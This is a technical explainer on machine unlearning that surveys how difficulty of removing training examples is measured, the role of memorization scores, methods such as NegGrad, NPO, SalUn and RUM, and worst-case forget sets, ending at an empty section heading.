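# Which training examples are hardest to remove from a model, and why

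## What does it mean to remove a training example, and how is difficulty measured?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain examples had never been in its training data. Cao and Yang coined the term in 2015. Most early work responded to privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and they may request this after a company has already trained a model on the data. Researchers have since applied the same methods to mislabelled images, outdated records, copyrighted text and "poisoned" examples that an attacker planted.

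*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) cites five earlier studies as evidence that unlearning methods reliably remove some examples but not others. Researchers have proposed that an example may persist because the model memorized it, trained on it many times, trained on it late, or represents it in much the same way as data that must be kept.

### Why deleting the file is not enough

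A neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output. Training starts from random weights and runs through the data in small batches. For each batch, the training program slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. An example therefore leaves its effect as tiny changes spread over millions or billions of weights. Each update starts from the weights left by the previous batch, so every later update depends partly on the earlier ones. Deleting a photograph from the company's disk doesn't change the weights.

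In 2021, Graves and colleagues proposed roughly this approach, which is to keep a log of all the updates and subtract those to which the example contributed. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) that the log takes a lot of storage, and that the result can be a poor approximation of a model that never trained on the data, because the later updates would have been different without the subtracted ones. Efficient methods with guarantees exist for convex models, whose error surface has a single valley. Deep networks are far from convex, which makes the effect of one example on the weights very hard to trace.

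### The retraining standard

Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples to remove, and a retain set, which holds everything else. The safest form of removal is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This model can't carry any influence from the forget set, so it is the usual standard of success. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) still starts from this standard.

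Retraining a large model from scratch for each deletion request is too expensive. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. Another exact method divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards held deleted examples. But if the forget set is spread across all the shards, this takes as much computation as full retraining, and the combined model may perform worse than a single large one. Approximate unlearning methods edit the existing model instead, usually without a guarantee.

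A model retrained without the forget set can still classify the examples in it correctly. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) gives the example of a dataset with many circles. A model retrained without two of the circles still classifies both correctly, because it learned enough from the others. Successful removal can therefore leave a model's answers unchanged. It only has to remove the additional effect of training on those particular examples. This goal, which the paper calls "untraining", is narrower than removing a whole concept.

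Comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one takes some care, because retraining twice does not give the same weights twice. The starting weights and the order of the batches depend on a random seed. The formal definition therefore compares two distributions of models: the spread that unlearning produces over many seeds, and the spread that retraining produces. It takes its form from differential privacy, a theory of how much one record may alter the output of a computation. Let $A$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the dataset, $S$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning algorithm. Then $U$ achieves $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-unlearning if, for every set $R$ of possible models,

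$$\Pr(A(D \setminus S) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(U(A(D), S, D) \in R) + \delta$$

$$\Pr(U(A(D), S, D) \in R) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(A(D \setminus S) \in R) + \delta$$

For any property a model might have, the chance that an unlearned model has it and the chance that a retrained model has it may differ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, and with $\varepsilon = 2$ it is more than 7. *Beyond Uniform Deletion* (2025) explains $\delta$ as a small probability that the strict bound fails in certain rare events. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, unlearned and retrained models have the same distribution and the unlearning is exact. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) places Guo and colleagues (2020) among the first to certify removal in this way. Versions of the definition differ in whether the bound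 must hold for every dataset and forget set, for one given pair, or only on average.

Kurmanji and colleagues describe two objections to using a retrained model as the standard. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching the retrained model's weights does not prove that a method removed anything. Goel and colleagues argued that changing a training setting, such as the learning rate, can change the distribution of retrained models, so a method may have worked even if its result does not match one particular retrained model. Both objections are strongest against comparing weights directly. Most experiments instead compare model outputs with the training settings held fixed, and a retrained model remains a reasonable standard for that comparison.

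### The methods that recur

For deep networks, researchers generally don't know the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ of an approximate method, so they run it and measure the resulting model. The same few families of methods recur in these experiments, and they fail in different ways.

Fine-tuning continues ordinary training on the retain set. It relies on "catastrophic forgetting", the tendency of networks to lose abilities they are no longer trained on. Kurmanji and colleagues found that fine-tuning preserves accuracy well but is poor at forgetting.

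Gradient ascent, often called NegGrad, reverses the training step, moving the weights so that the loss (the model's error) on the forget set rises. Nothing in the method protects the rest of the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested it in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The model's general performance soon fell to zero. The model briefly became more like the retrained model, then far less like it, and its output turned to gibberish. This happens because the steps don't shrink once the model has stopped predicting an example, so the weights keep moving.

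NegGrad+, which Kurmanji and colleagues introduced, combines ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) treats the whole family as one method in which a weight $\beta$ balances ascent and descent, with $\beta = 1$ giving plain fine-tuning and $\beta = 0$ giving plain gradient ascent. SCRUB, from the same group as NegGrad+, trains the new model towards the original model's outputs on the retain set and away from them on the forget set. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) points out that combined ascent and descent cannot drive up the loss on a randomly chosen forget set without making the model worse in general, because such a set is statistically just another sample from the population the model is meant to handle.

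Relabelling methods train the model on the forget examples with random labels. The plain version, "random label", adjusts all the weights. SalUn (saliency unlearning) first identifies the weights that matter most for the forget set and changes only those. *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) describes a variant that then trains on both the retain set and the relabelled forget set.

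Language models have their own family, adapted from methods that train a model on human preferences between answers. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, treats each forget-set answer as a rejected one. Zhang and colleagues define its loss, averaged over the forget set, as

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability before unlearning began, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how sharply the loss reacts. The resulting update is the gradient-ascent update times a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta / (\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^\beta)$. That weight equals 1 at the start. With $\beta = 1$ it has dropped to about 0.18 by the time the answer is a tenth as likely as before,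 so the push fades as the example goes. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simplified setting, NPO drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU it gave reasonable results when removing half of the data, where earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

NPO compares the model's probability of giving each answer with the original model's. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that this makes NPO keep suppressing answers that the original model rarely produced, at the expense of answers it had strongly memorized. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the comparison and uses the answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). It came closer than NPO to the retrained model on the strongly memorized part of TOFU. But the comparison had also helped keep the model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025)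 found that models trained with SimNPO often move far from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even with an added loss that protects the retain set.

### Three measures of difficulty

"Hard to remove" has at least three meanings in this literature.

- The gap to the retrained model: how far the unlearned model still is from the standard after a method has run with given settings. For image classifiers this is usually a difference in accuracy. TOFU uses "forget quality", the p-value of a statistical test for whether the two models' answers about the forgotten authors differ.
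- The number of steps needed: how many updates it takes to reach some chosen level of forgetting. This matters because unlearning has to be cheap to be worth doing at all. The organisers of a 2023 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, cut off any entry that ran for more than roughly 20% of the time that retraining takes.
- Collateral damage at a fixed level of forgetting: how much performance on other data the model has lost by the time it reaches that level. Without fixing the level the number means little, since a method that does nothing causes no damage, and a model that answers "I don't know" to every question has in a sense forgotten perfectly.

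An example can be hard to remove by one measure of difficulty and easy by another. In *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a translation model with 220 million parameters, small for 2024, on English and German sentence pairs. The training data included both ordinary sentence pairs and canaries, which were random strings of ten characters. They then ran gradient ascent on sets of 512 examples, each set containing only one kind. After a single pass of 16 steps, the model had lost its preference for the ordinary sentences, but its translation quality had fallen quickly. The canaries were still more likely under the model than random strings it had never trained on, but removing them had harmed translation quality much less. The canaries were therefore harder to remove as measured by steps, but easier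 as measured by damage to translation quality. The experiment used only one trained model and one reference model, and the gradient ascent included no protection for the retain set, which Baluta and colleagues suspect may be necessary.

### Scores that combine or estimate them

Many experiments report a single number. Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, introduced the tug-of-war score, or ToW:

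$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1 - \Delta_{\mathrm{forget}})(1 - \Delta_{\mathrm{retain}})(1 - \Delta_{\mathrm{test}})$$

Each $\Delta$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models on the forget set, the retain set or a test set of fresh examples. A score of 1 means the accuracies match on all three sets. Suppose the retrained model's accuracy is 60% on the forget set, 99% on the retain set and 90% on the test set, and the unlearned model's is 75%, 97% and 88%. The gaps are 0.15, 0.02 and 0.02, so the score is 0.85 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.82.

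This unlearned model retains too much of the forget set. A model with 45% on the forget set and the same other figures would also score 0.82, though it has removed too much. So would a model with 58% on the forget set, 97% on the retained data and 75% on fresh data, which removed almost exactly the right amount but performs much worse on fresh data. ToW combines the gap on the forget set with collateral damage, and it does not include the number of steps. A low score shows that a forget set was hard for a method, but the three factors are needed to see in which sense.

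Accuracy is also a coarse way to look for traces of an example, so many studies add a membership inference attack, which guesses from a model's outputs whether an example was in its training data. Such attacks work because models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on. When used to test unlearning, the attack has to distinguish examples the model trained on and then unlearned from examples it never trained on. Kurmanji and colleagues trained a simple classifier to do this from the model's losses, with equal numbers of both kinds, so 50% accuracy is no better than chance and means the unlearning method succeeded. In one of their tests, the forget set was a whole class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The attack was right 71% of the time before unlearning, 76% after fine-tuning, 52% after SCRUB and 49% on the retrained model. An unusually high loss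 reveals an unlearned example just as an unusually low one does, so raising the loss as far as possible does not defeat the attack. Hayes and colleagues showed that attacks fitted to each example separately are considerably stronger than a single classifier used for all examples.

Attacks of this kind also lead back to the formal definition. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how the NeurIPS competition scored its entries, which had to remove people's faces from a model that guesses age. For each forget-set example, the organisers collected the confidence of many unlearned models and many retrained ones, and searched for the cut-offs that best told the two groups apart. From the false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR) of the best rule they computed

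$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\mathrm{FNR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}\right\}$$

If $\delta$ is negligible, the estimate is log 9 (about 2.2) when both error rates are 10%, and zero when both are 50%. A stronger attack might find a difference that these cut-offs missed, so a low estimate is weaker evidence than a high one. The procedure gives every example its own $\varepsilon$, so we can compare how hard different examples were to remove under the same method.

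Attack results also complicate measuring difficulty by the number of unlearning steps. Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, on a set of instructions plus 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts and 100 false statements, and then tried to remove each group by further training on the rest of the data. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes. From the third pass on they became easier to detect again, and by the tenth the attack did as well as before unlearning, because the model now gave them abnormally large losses. For the private facts and the false statements, attack accuracy fell slowly and never dropped below 80%. Random strings were thus quick to hide under this method and test, though they had been slow to remove by gradient ascent in the translation model, where a different test was used.

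## Are memorized examples harder to remove?

A model can learn the random strings in the last two experiments only by memorizing them, because nothing else in the training data helps to predict them. Models also memorize parts of ordinary datasets, and several researchers have proposed that these parts are the hardest to remove. Image classifiers allow a fairly direct test of this, because Vitaly Feldman's 2020 definition of memorization gives every training example a number.

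### The memorization score

The memorization score is how much more often models predict an example correctly when it was in their training data than when it was not. For example $i$, with image $x_i$ and label $y_i$, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(A, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim A(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim A(D \setminus i)}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where $A$ is the training algorithm, $D$ the dataset and $f$ a model from one training run. Suppose that 98% of the models trained with a certain photograph label it correctly, and only 12% of those trained without it do. Its score is 0.98 − 0.12 = 0.86. For a typical photograph of a car the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives 0.01. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of memorization research, describe the score as "self-influence", the effect that an example has on the model's prediction for that same example.

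An example scores high only if models get it right after training on it and wrong otherwise. This happens with mislabelled images. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", the other cat photographs teach the model to answer "cat", so it learns to answer "dog" only by training on that photograph. It also happens with atypical images, such as an aerial view of a boat in a dataset full of side views. An image scores near zero if models get it wrong even after training on it, or if the dataset contains an exact copy, since models can still learn from the copy when the image is left out.

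Feldman argued that some memorization is necessary for good performance. When a dataset contains many rare kinds of image, a model has to memorize some of those images to recognise similar ones later. As Usynin and colleagues explain, a useful rare image and a mislabelled one look statistically the same during training, so the model memorizes both.

The score takes a lot of computation because the second half of the formula requires a separate set of models for each example, trained without it. Feldman and Zhang reduced the computation by training many models, each on a random part of the data, and comparing, for every example, the models trained on it with those that weren't. Each training run then contributes to the estimate for every example, but the method still takes hundreds or thousands of runs. Figures in the 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues imply that scoring CIFAR-10 took about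 950 times as much computation as retraining once.

### How much of the link is true by definition

The formula compares models trained with an example to models trained without it. Unlearning starts with the first kind of model and tries to turn it into the second. If the forget set is a single example, its memorization score therefore equals the average accuracy gap that unlearning has to close on that example. For the photograph that scored 0.86, unlearning has to lower the chance of a correct answer from 98% to 12%. For the car, that chance barely has to change.

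With larger forget sets the match is only approximate. The score measures the effect of leaving out one example at a time, while the retrained model is trained without the whole forget set, including examples that may have helped the model classify each other. Still, the score's definition almost guarantees that, before unlearning, the original model's predictions on a highly memorized set are far from the retrained model's.

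Only an experiment can show how much of the gap unlearning methods close, whether they overshoot, and how much they damage the model's performance on other data. The definition doesn't determine any of this, and a perfect method would do equally well on every forget set.

### The experiment on low, middle and high scores

Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They ranked each dataset's training images by memorization score and built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those with scores nearest 0.5, and those with the highest scores. They then ran eight unlearning methods on each set, using the settings that gave each method its best tug-of-war score (ToW, where 1 means a perfect match with the retrained model's accuracies). The table shows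 the results for six of the methods and for the original model with no unlearning.

| | CIFAR-10, low | CIFAR-10, middle | CIFAR-10, high | CIFAR-100, low | CIFAR-100, middle | CIFAR-100, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.988 | 0.723 | 0.231 | 0.983 | 0.516 | 0.026 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.933 | 0.884 | 0.760 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.768 |
| NegGrad | 0.938 | 0.738 | 0.325 | 0.680 | 0.564 | 0.270 |
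| NegGrad+ | 0.965 | 0.831 | 0.661 | 0.986 | 0.917 | 0.889 |
| SCRUB | 0.988 | 0.923 | 0.780 | 0.982 | 0.761 | 0.594 |
| SalUn | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.886 | 0.964 | 0.564 | 0.538 |
| Random label | 0.709 | 0.548 | 0.877 | 0.770 | 0.548 | 0.409 |

As memorization rose, every method did worse on both datasets except the two relabelling methods at the bottom of the table. The two methods that the table omits also did worse.

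The top row shows how much of this comes from the starting distance. The retrained CIFAR-10 models still classified 99.7% of the low-scoring images correctly, compared with 73.6% of the middle set and 23.4% of the high set, while the original model got 100% on all three. On the low set, leaving the original model unchanged was already almost perfect, and no method improved on it meaningfully.

The accuracies behind the scores suggest that highly memorized images were not always harder to remove relative to how far their accuracy had to fall to match the retrained model. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 82.9% on the middle set, closing about 65% of the gap to the retrained model, and to 45.8% on the high set, closing about 71%. NegGrad+ closed about 45% of the gap on the middle set and 67% on the high set. Both methods still scored worse on the high set, mainly because the gap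 there was much larger to begin with. Plain NegGrad closed a smaller share of the gap on the high set (19%) than on the middle set (27%). The accuracies are averages of three runs with wide error bars, so these shares are rough.

Collateral damage is better evidence that memorized examples are hard to remove, and not just by definition. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ left the model's accuracy on fresh images 0.3 points below the retrained model's after removing the low set, 3.3 after the middle set and 5.8 after the high set. With fine-tuning, the gaps were 2.4, 7.3 and 10.2 points. The pattern reversed for fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, where the gap shrank from 4.7 points after removing the low set to 1.0 after the high set.

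The same paper found that forget sets are also harder to remove when the model represents them much like the retain set, and that this property is separate from memorization.

### Why relabelling methods reversed the trend

SalUn and random label train the model to give wrong answers on the forget set. On CIFAR-10 they did best on the highly memorized images, where SalUn scored higher than any other method.

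This makes sense because the retrained model gets most of the highly memorized images wrong, so a method that forces wrong answers ends up with similar accuracy. SalUn got 32.3% of them right, compared with 23.4% for the retrained model. On the low set, the retrained model gets 99.7% right, so forcing wrong answers makes the match worse. SalUn cut accuracy there to 81.3%. It also cut accuracy too far on the middle set, to 51.1%, compared with 73.6% for the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues call this "overforgetting".

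Over-forgetting also makes the removed images easy to spot by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. Zhao and colleagues trained a membership inference attack that uses a model's confidence to distinguish retained images from images the model was never trained on. The attack classified 1% of the low-scoring forget set as never trained on when applied to the retrained model, and 96% when applied to the SalUn model.

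There are two reasons to be cautious about the reversal. With gentle enough settings, SalUn would barely change the model, which would then score about 0.988 on the low set. SalUn's 0.774 therefore partly reflects the settings that Zhao and colleagues tried, which ran for at least five passes with a learning rate of at least 0.005. More importantly, the reversal did not appear on CIFAR-100, although the paper describes it in general terms. There, SalUn matched the retrained model's accuracy on the low set. On the high set it still classified 33.6% of the images correctly, against a target of 2.6%, even though it cut accuracy on fresh images by more than 11 points. The paper doesn't explain why the two datasets differ.

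### Splitting the forget set by memorization

A real deletion request will probably mix memorized and unmemorized examples, and the table suggests that no single method suits both. Zhao and colleagues therefore proposed the Refined-Unlearning Meta-algorithm, or RUM. It divides the forget set into groups with similar memorization scores and removes one group at a time, starting each step from the model produced by the previous one. Groups not yet removed count as part of the retain set. RUM can use the same method for every group or a different one for each.

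They tested it on a forget set of 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, made up of the 1,000 with the lowest memorization scores, the 1,000 with scores nearest to 0.5 and the 1,000 with the highest. Fine-tuning scored 0.849 when it removed all 3,000 images in one pass and 0.937 when it removed the three groups one at a time. With the same change, NegGrad+ rose from 0.802 to 0.879 and SalUn from 0.731 to 0.887.

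To check whether working in three smaller steps helps by itself, Zhao and colleagues also split the same images into three groups at random. Fine-tuning then scored 0.712, NegGrad+ 0.632 and SalUn 0.727, all below their scores for a single pass. So the gain came from grouping images with similar memorization scores. The evidence is less clear if we measure success by the membership inference attack. For fine-tuning, the attack's result differed from that for the retrained model by 0.099 with memorization groups and 0.098 with random ones.

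The full version of RUM left the low group alone, applied fine-tuning to the middle group and used SalUn on the high group. It scored 0.965, the best result in the experiment. Zhao and colleagues picked this combination from their earlier results on the same dataset and type of network, so RUM would probably score somewhat lower on unfamiliar data. On CIFAR-100, NegGrad+ worked best for all three groups, and grouping raised its score from 0.861 to 0.921.

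For SalUn, part of the benefit came from later steps correcting earlier over-forgetting. It over-forgot the low group when removing it first, but accuracy on those images recovered in later steps. Reversing the order gave almost the same ToW score (0.881 instead of 0.887), but the gap with the retrained model on the membership attack grew from 0.031 to 0.221.

Computing the memorization scores for RUM takes hundreds of training runs, far more compute than retraining without the forget set. The method therefore only makes sense with a substitute for the score that takes much less compute. Zhao and colleagues got similar gains from one based on the model's confidence during training, and *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning* (2024) compares several others.

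### Later tests on image classifiers

*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2025) repeated the low, middle and high comparison on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with forget sets of about 5% of the training data. On ImageNet the main trend held. A method that combines ascent and descent, as NegGrad+ does, scored 0.885 on the low set, 0.842 on the middle set and 0.788 on the high set. SalUn's scores fell more steeply, from 0.950 to 0.718 to 0.450, whereas on CIFAR-10 it had shown the opposite trend.

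The results on CIFAR-100 were less consistent. The ascent-and-descent method again did worst on the high set, but random label, SalUn and some others did best on the middle set. SCRUB scored 0.127 on the low set, which should have been the easiest, and 0.976 on the same set with a different optimizer. If changing the optimizer can affect a score that much, small differences between forget sets are not very informative.

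Tang and Khanna also changed the ToW formula to keep the sign of each accuracy difference instead of taking its absolute value, so that an unlearned model could score higher for beating the retrained one on fresh data. But this also rewards over-forgetting. If the retrained model gets 60% of the forget set right and the unlearned model gets 40%, the original formula multiplies the score by 0.8 and the new one multiplies it by 1.2. Their results therefore support the main trend but are a weaker test of the reversal, which depended on penalizing over-forgetting.

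They mainly wanted to know whether training with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) makes memorized examples easier to remove. SAM first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the update there, and then applies it to the original weights. This favours "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights don't raise the loss much. Earlier work had shown that SAM reduces the memorization of noise, so one might expect it to help with forgetting too.

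Tang and Khanna proved that, in a simplified two-layer network, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) still suppresses noise in the retain set. But when the same training run also raises the loss on the forget set, SAM overfits to those examples about as much as ordinary training does. In their experiments, SAM usually gave better overall scores by preserving performance on the retained data, while ordinary training often reduced accuracy on the forget set further.

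They concluded that overfitting to the forget set can be useful if it is contained. Their method, Sharp MinMax, divides the weights into two groups. It trains one on the retain set with SAM and deliberately pushes the other towards "sharp" solutions on the forget set. Compared with the ascent-and-descent method on ImageNet, this raised the score from 0.788 to 0.865 on the high-memorization set, but only from 0.885 to 0.900 on the low-memorization set. Highly memorized images were still the hardest to remove, but by a much smaller margin. A good part of the difficulty in the earlier experiments therefore seems to come from the methods rather than the images.

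All of these experiments used convolutional networks, which build up an image from small neighbouring regions. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) tests transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer and are usually pretrained. It finds the same long tail of heavily memorized images, and reports that splitting the forget set with RUM again improves on the plain methods. On CIFAR-10, the transformers memorized slightly less on average, perhaps because they had already learned most of what they needed in pretraining.

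### When removal needs more memorization

In another sense of the word, more memorization makes removal easier. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) measure this kind of memorization as the amount of information a trained model carries about its whole dataset. They study methods, such as plain gradient ascent, that receive only the model and the forget set.

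A very simple model could learn a cut-off from numbers labelled "positive" by storing the smallest one. It would store 3 whether the positives were 3, 5 and 9 or 3, 8 and 9. If someone asks to delete the 3, retraining without it gives a cut-off of 5 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. An unlearning method that has only the model and the request can't give the right answer in both cases, because the model and the request are identical and the next-smallest number wasn't stored.

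Radić and colleagues prove that the same problem affects some standard learning algorithms, including a common version of the support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with the widest possible margin. They show that a cut-off model must store information in proportion to $m$ to support deleting up to $m$ examples, while ordinary training stores only a single boundary point.

This is consistent with the image experiments. In the cut-off model, the 3 has a memorization score of 1, since the model classifies it as positive only if it was in the training data. The other points score 0, and deleting one of them changes nothing. So the memorized example is still the hard one to remove. Removing it would be easier if the model had kept more information about the *other* examples, or if the unlearning method had access to them, as most of the methods in the table do.

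### Evidence from language models

This kind of test is harder to run on language models. Retraining a large one hundreds of times is impractical, and a passage of text has no single label that a model gets right or wrong. In *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint*, Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) point out that the original tests of RUM covered only ResNet image classifiers, and they consider that its scores take too much compute for language models. Their method adjusts how strongly it unlearns each example based on how closely the example resembles the retained data.

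Baluta and colleagues made one of the more direct attempts to answer this question, using the small translation model described earlier. They defined the memorization of a text as the natural logarithm of its probability under a model trained on it, minus the natural logarithm of its probability under a model not trained on it. A text that training made 1,000 times more likely scores about 6.9. They then grouped ordinary sentence pairs by how improbable they were under the model not trained on them. Among sentences that appeared 100 times in training, this improbability correlated closely with memorization.

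Removing the most improbable group by gradient ascent gave a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality than removing the others. So the sentences most like memorized ones were, if anything, a little easier to remove, as measured by collateral damage. But according to the paper's overview of its experiments, more memorized examples do more damage. This is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and it comes from only one model of each kind.

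*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes another score, Memory Removal Difficulty, which measures how much the probability of a text changes after small changes to the model's weights. If the probability hardly changes, the text counts as heavily memorized and hard to remove. Feldman's score measures how far a prediction has to move rather than how easily it moves. A prediction that has to move far could still respond quickly to each update, as the share of the gap that NegGrad+ closed on CIFAR-10 suggests.

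Researchers have not settled on which of these measures of difficulty to use. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* compared Memory Removal Difficulty with its own score, which is based on the internal pathways a model uses to process an example. The correlation between the two was only −0.27 across the invented biographies in TOFU, so at most one of them can be a good general measure of difficulty.

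Some benchmarks may also involve too little memorization to test removal methods. *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (2026) argues that models in existing benchmarks for vision-language systems, which take both images and text, never properly learned the invented people they were supposed to forget. As with the low-scoring CIFAR images, a method can then look successful while doing almost nothing. The paper proposes a benchmark that makes sure the model has learned these people before testing whether it can forget them.

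Larger language models memorize more, so comparing model sizes indirectly tests whether memorized examples are harder to remove. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that larger models reproduced the target text more faithfully before unlearning. After unlearning with either SimNPO or the paper's own method, the larger models kept more of their other abilities. Their forget-set scores were similar to those of smaller models, so the greater initial memorization did not leave more behind. However, a model can still store information that its answers don't reveal. In the vision-language experiments, aggressive unlearning made models worse at producing the target facts but raised a separate measure of how exposed those facts remained.

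## Why do some examples that were never memorized seem impossible to remove?

In the memorization experiments, the least memorized images were so easy to remove that leaving the model unchanged worked almost perfectly. *Challenging Forgets* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) seems to have found the opposite. It searched for the forget sets that are hardest to remove, and the search selected ordinary images that a model still classifies correctly after full retraining without them. Both papers used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their results are compatible because the papers define removal differently.

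### Searching for the worst forget set

Most earlier tests on image classifiers removed images at random. The results varied from draw to draw and gave little idea of how badly a method could do on an especially hard set. Fan and colleagues searched for such a set. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so they used bi-level optimization, in which one optimization problem contains another.

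Each training example $z_i$ gets a variable $w_i$, which is 1 if the example is in the forget set and 0 if it isn't. The inner problem produces a model that has unlearned the current set:

$$\theta_u(w) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \big[(1 - w_i)\,\ell(\theta; z_i) - w_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\ell$ for its loss. This is the same combination of ascent and descent as in NegGrad+. The outer problem then looks for the set on which this worked least well:

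$$\min_w \sum_i w_i\,\ell(\theta_u(w); z_i) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The forget set has a fixed size $m$. A low loss means that the model still predicts an example well, so the solution is the set of $m$ examples that the model predicts best after an attempt to unlearn them. The last term is a small penalty that keeps the search stable.

Changing $w$ also changes the inner model, so solving the outer problem would normally require differentiating through a whole training run. Fan and colleagues avoid this with signSGD, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient to decide whether to move that weight up or down by a fixed amount. A tiny change in $w$ almost never flips a sign, so the inner model's derivative with respect to $w$ is zero almost everywhere. The outer gradient for example $i$ is then $\ell(\theta_u; z_i) + 2\gamma w_i$, the example's current loss plus a small penalty.

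In practice, they let each $w_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. They train the inner model for ten passes, shift weight towards the examples with the lowest loss, and repeat this about 20 times. The $m$ examples with the highest weights form the worst-case forget set.

Neither formula involves a retrained model, so an example counts as hard if the unlearned model still predicts it correctly, even if a model that never trained on it would too.

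### Results on random and worst-case sets

Fan and colleagues tested retraining and nine approximate methods on forget sets containing 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the training data. The table shows the percentage of the forget set that the model misclassified after retraining and after each of six approximate methods.

| | 1%, random | 1%, worst | 5%, random | 5%, worst | 10%, random | 10%, worst | 20%, random | 20%, worst |
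|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 8.9 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with sparse weights | 5.9 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random label | 7.3 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| SalUn | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
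| Boundary shrinking | 0.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 39.6 | 5.7 | 29.8 | 20.7 | 40.6 |

A model retrained without a random set of images misclassified 5–6% of that set, similar to its error rate on new images, while a model retrained without a worst-case set misclassified none of that set, whatever its size. A membership inference attack on the retrained models correctly classified at most 0.03% of the worst-case images as never trained on, compared with 13–14% of the random ones. So if removing the worst-case images means that the model should fail on them, even retraining without them doesn't achieve it.

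The fine-tuned model also made almost no errors on the worst-case sets, so it matched the retrained model. Fine-tuning only the last layer came closest. At 10%, its average gap to the retrained model was 0.08 percentage points across four measures: accuracy on the forget set, the retain set and fresh images, and the attack result. But this method also left the random sets almost untouched, so it probably changed the model very little. It did well on the worst-case sets because there was very little to remove from them.

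The relabelling methods over-forgot, as they had on CIFAR-10 images with low memorization scores. At 10%, boundary shrinking (another method that assigns wrong labels) reduced accuracy on fresh images to 72%, compared with 95% for the retrained model. After SalUn, the model still classified 99% of the worst-case images correctly, but the attack labelled 96% of them as never trained on, compared with none for the retrained model. A high score on this attack can look like thorough forgetting, but Fan and colleagues warn that it gives a false sense of success.

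### Whether the selected images are typical

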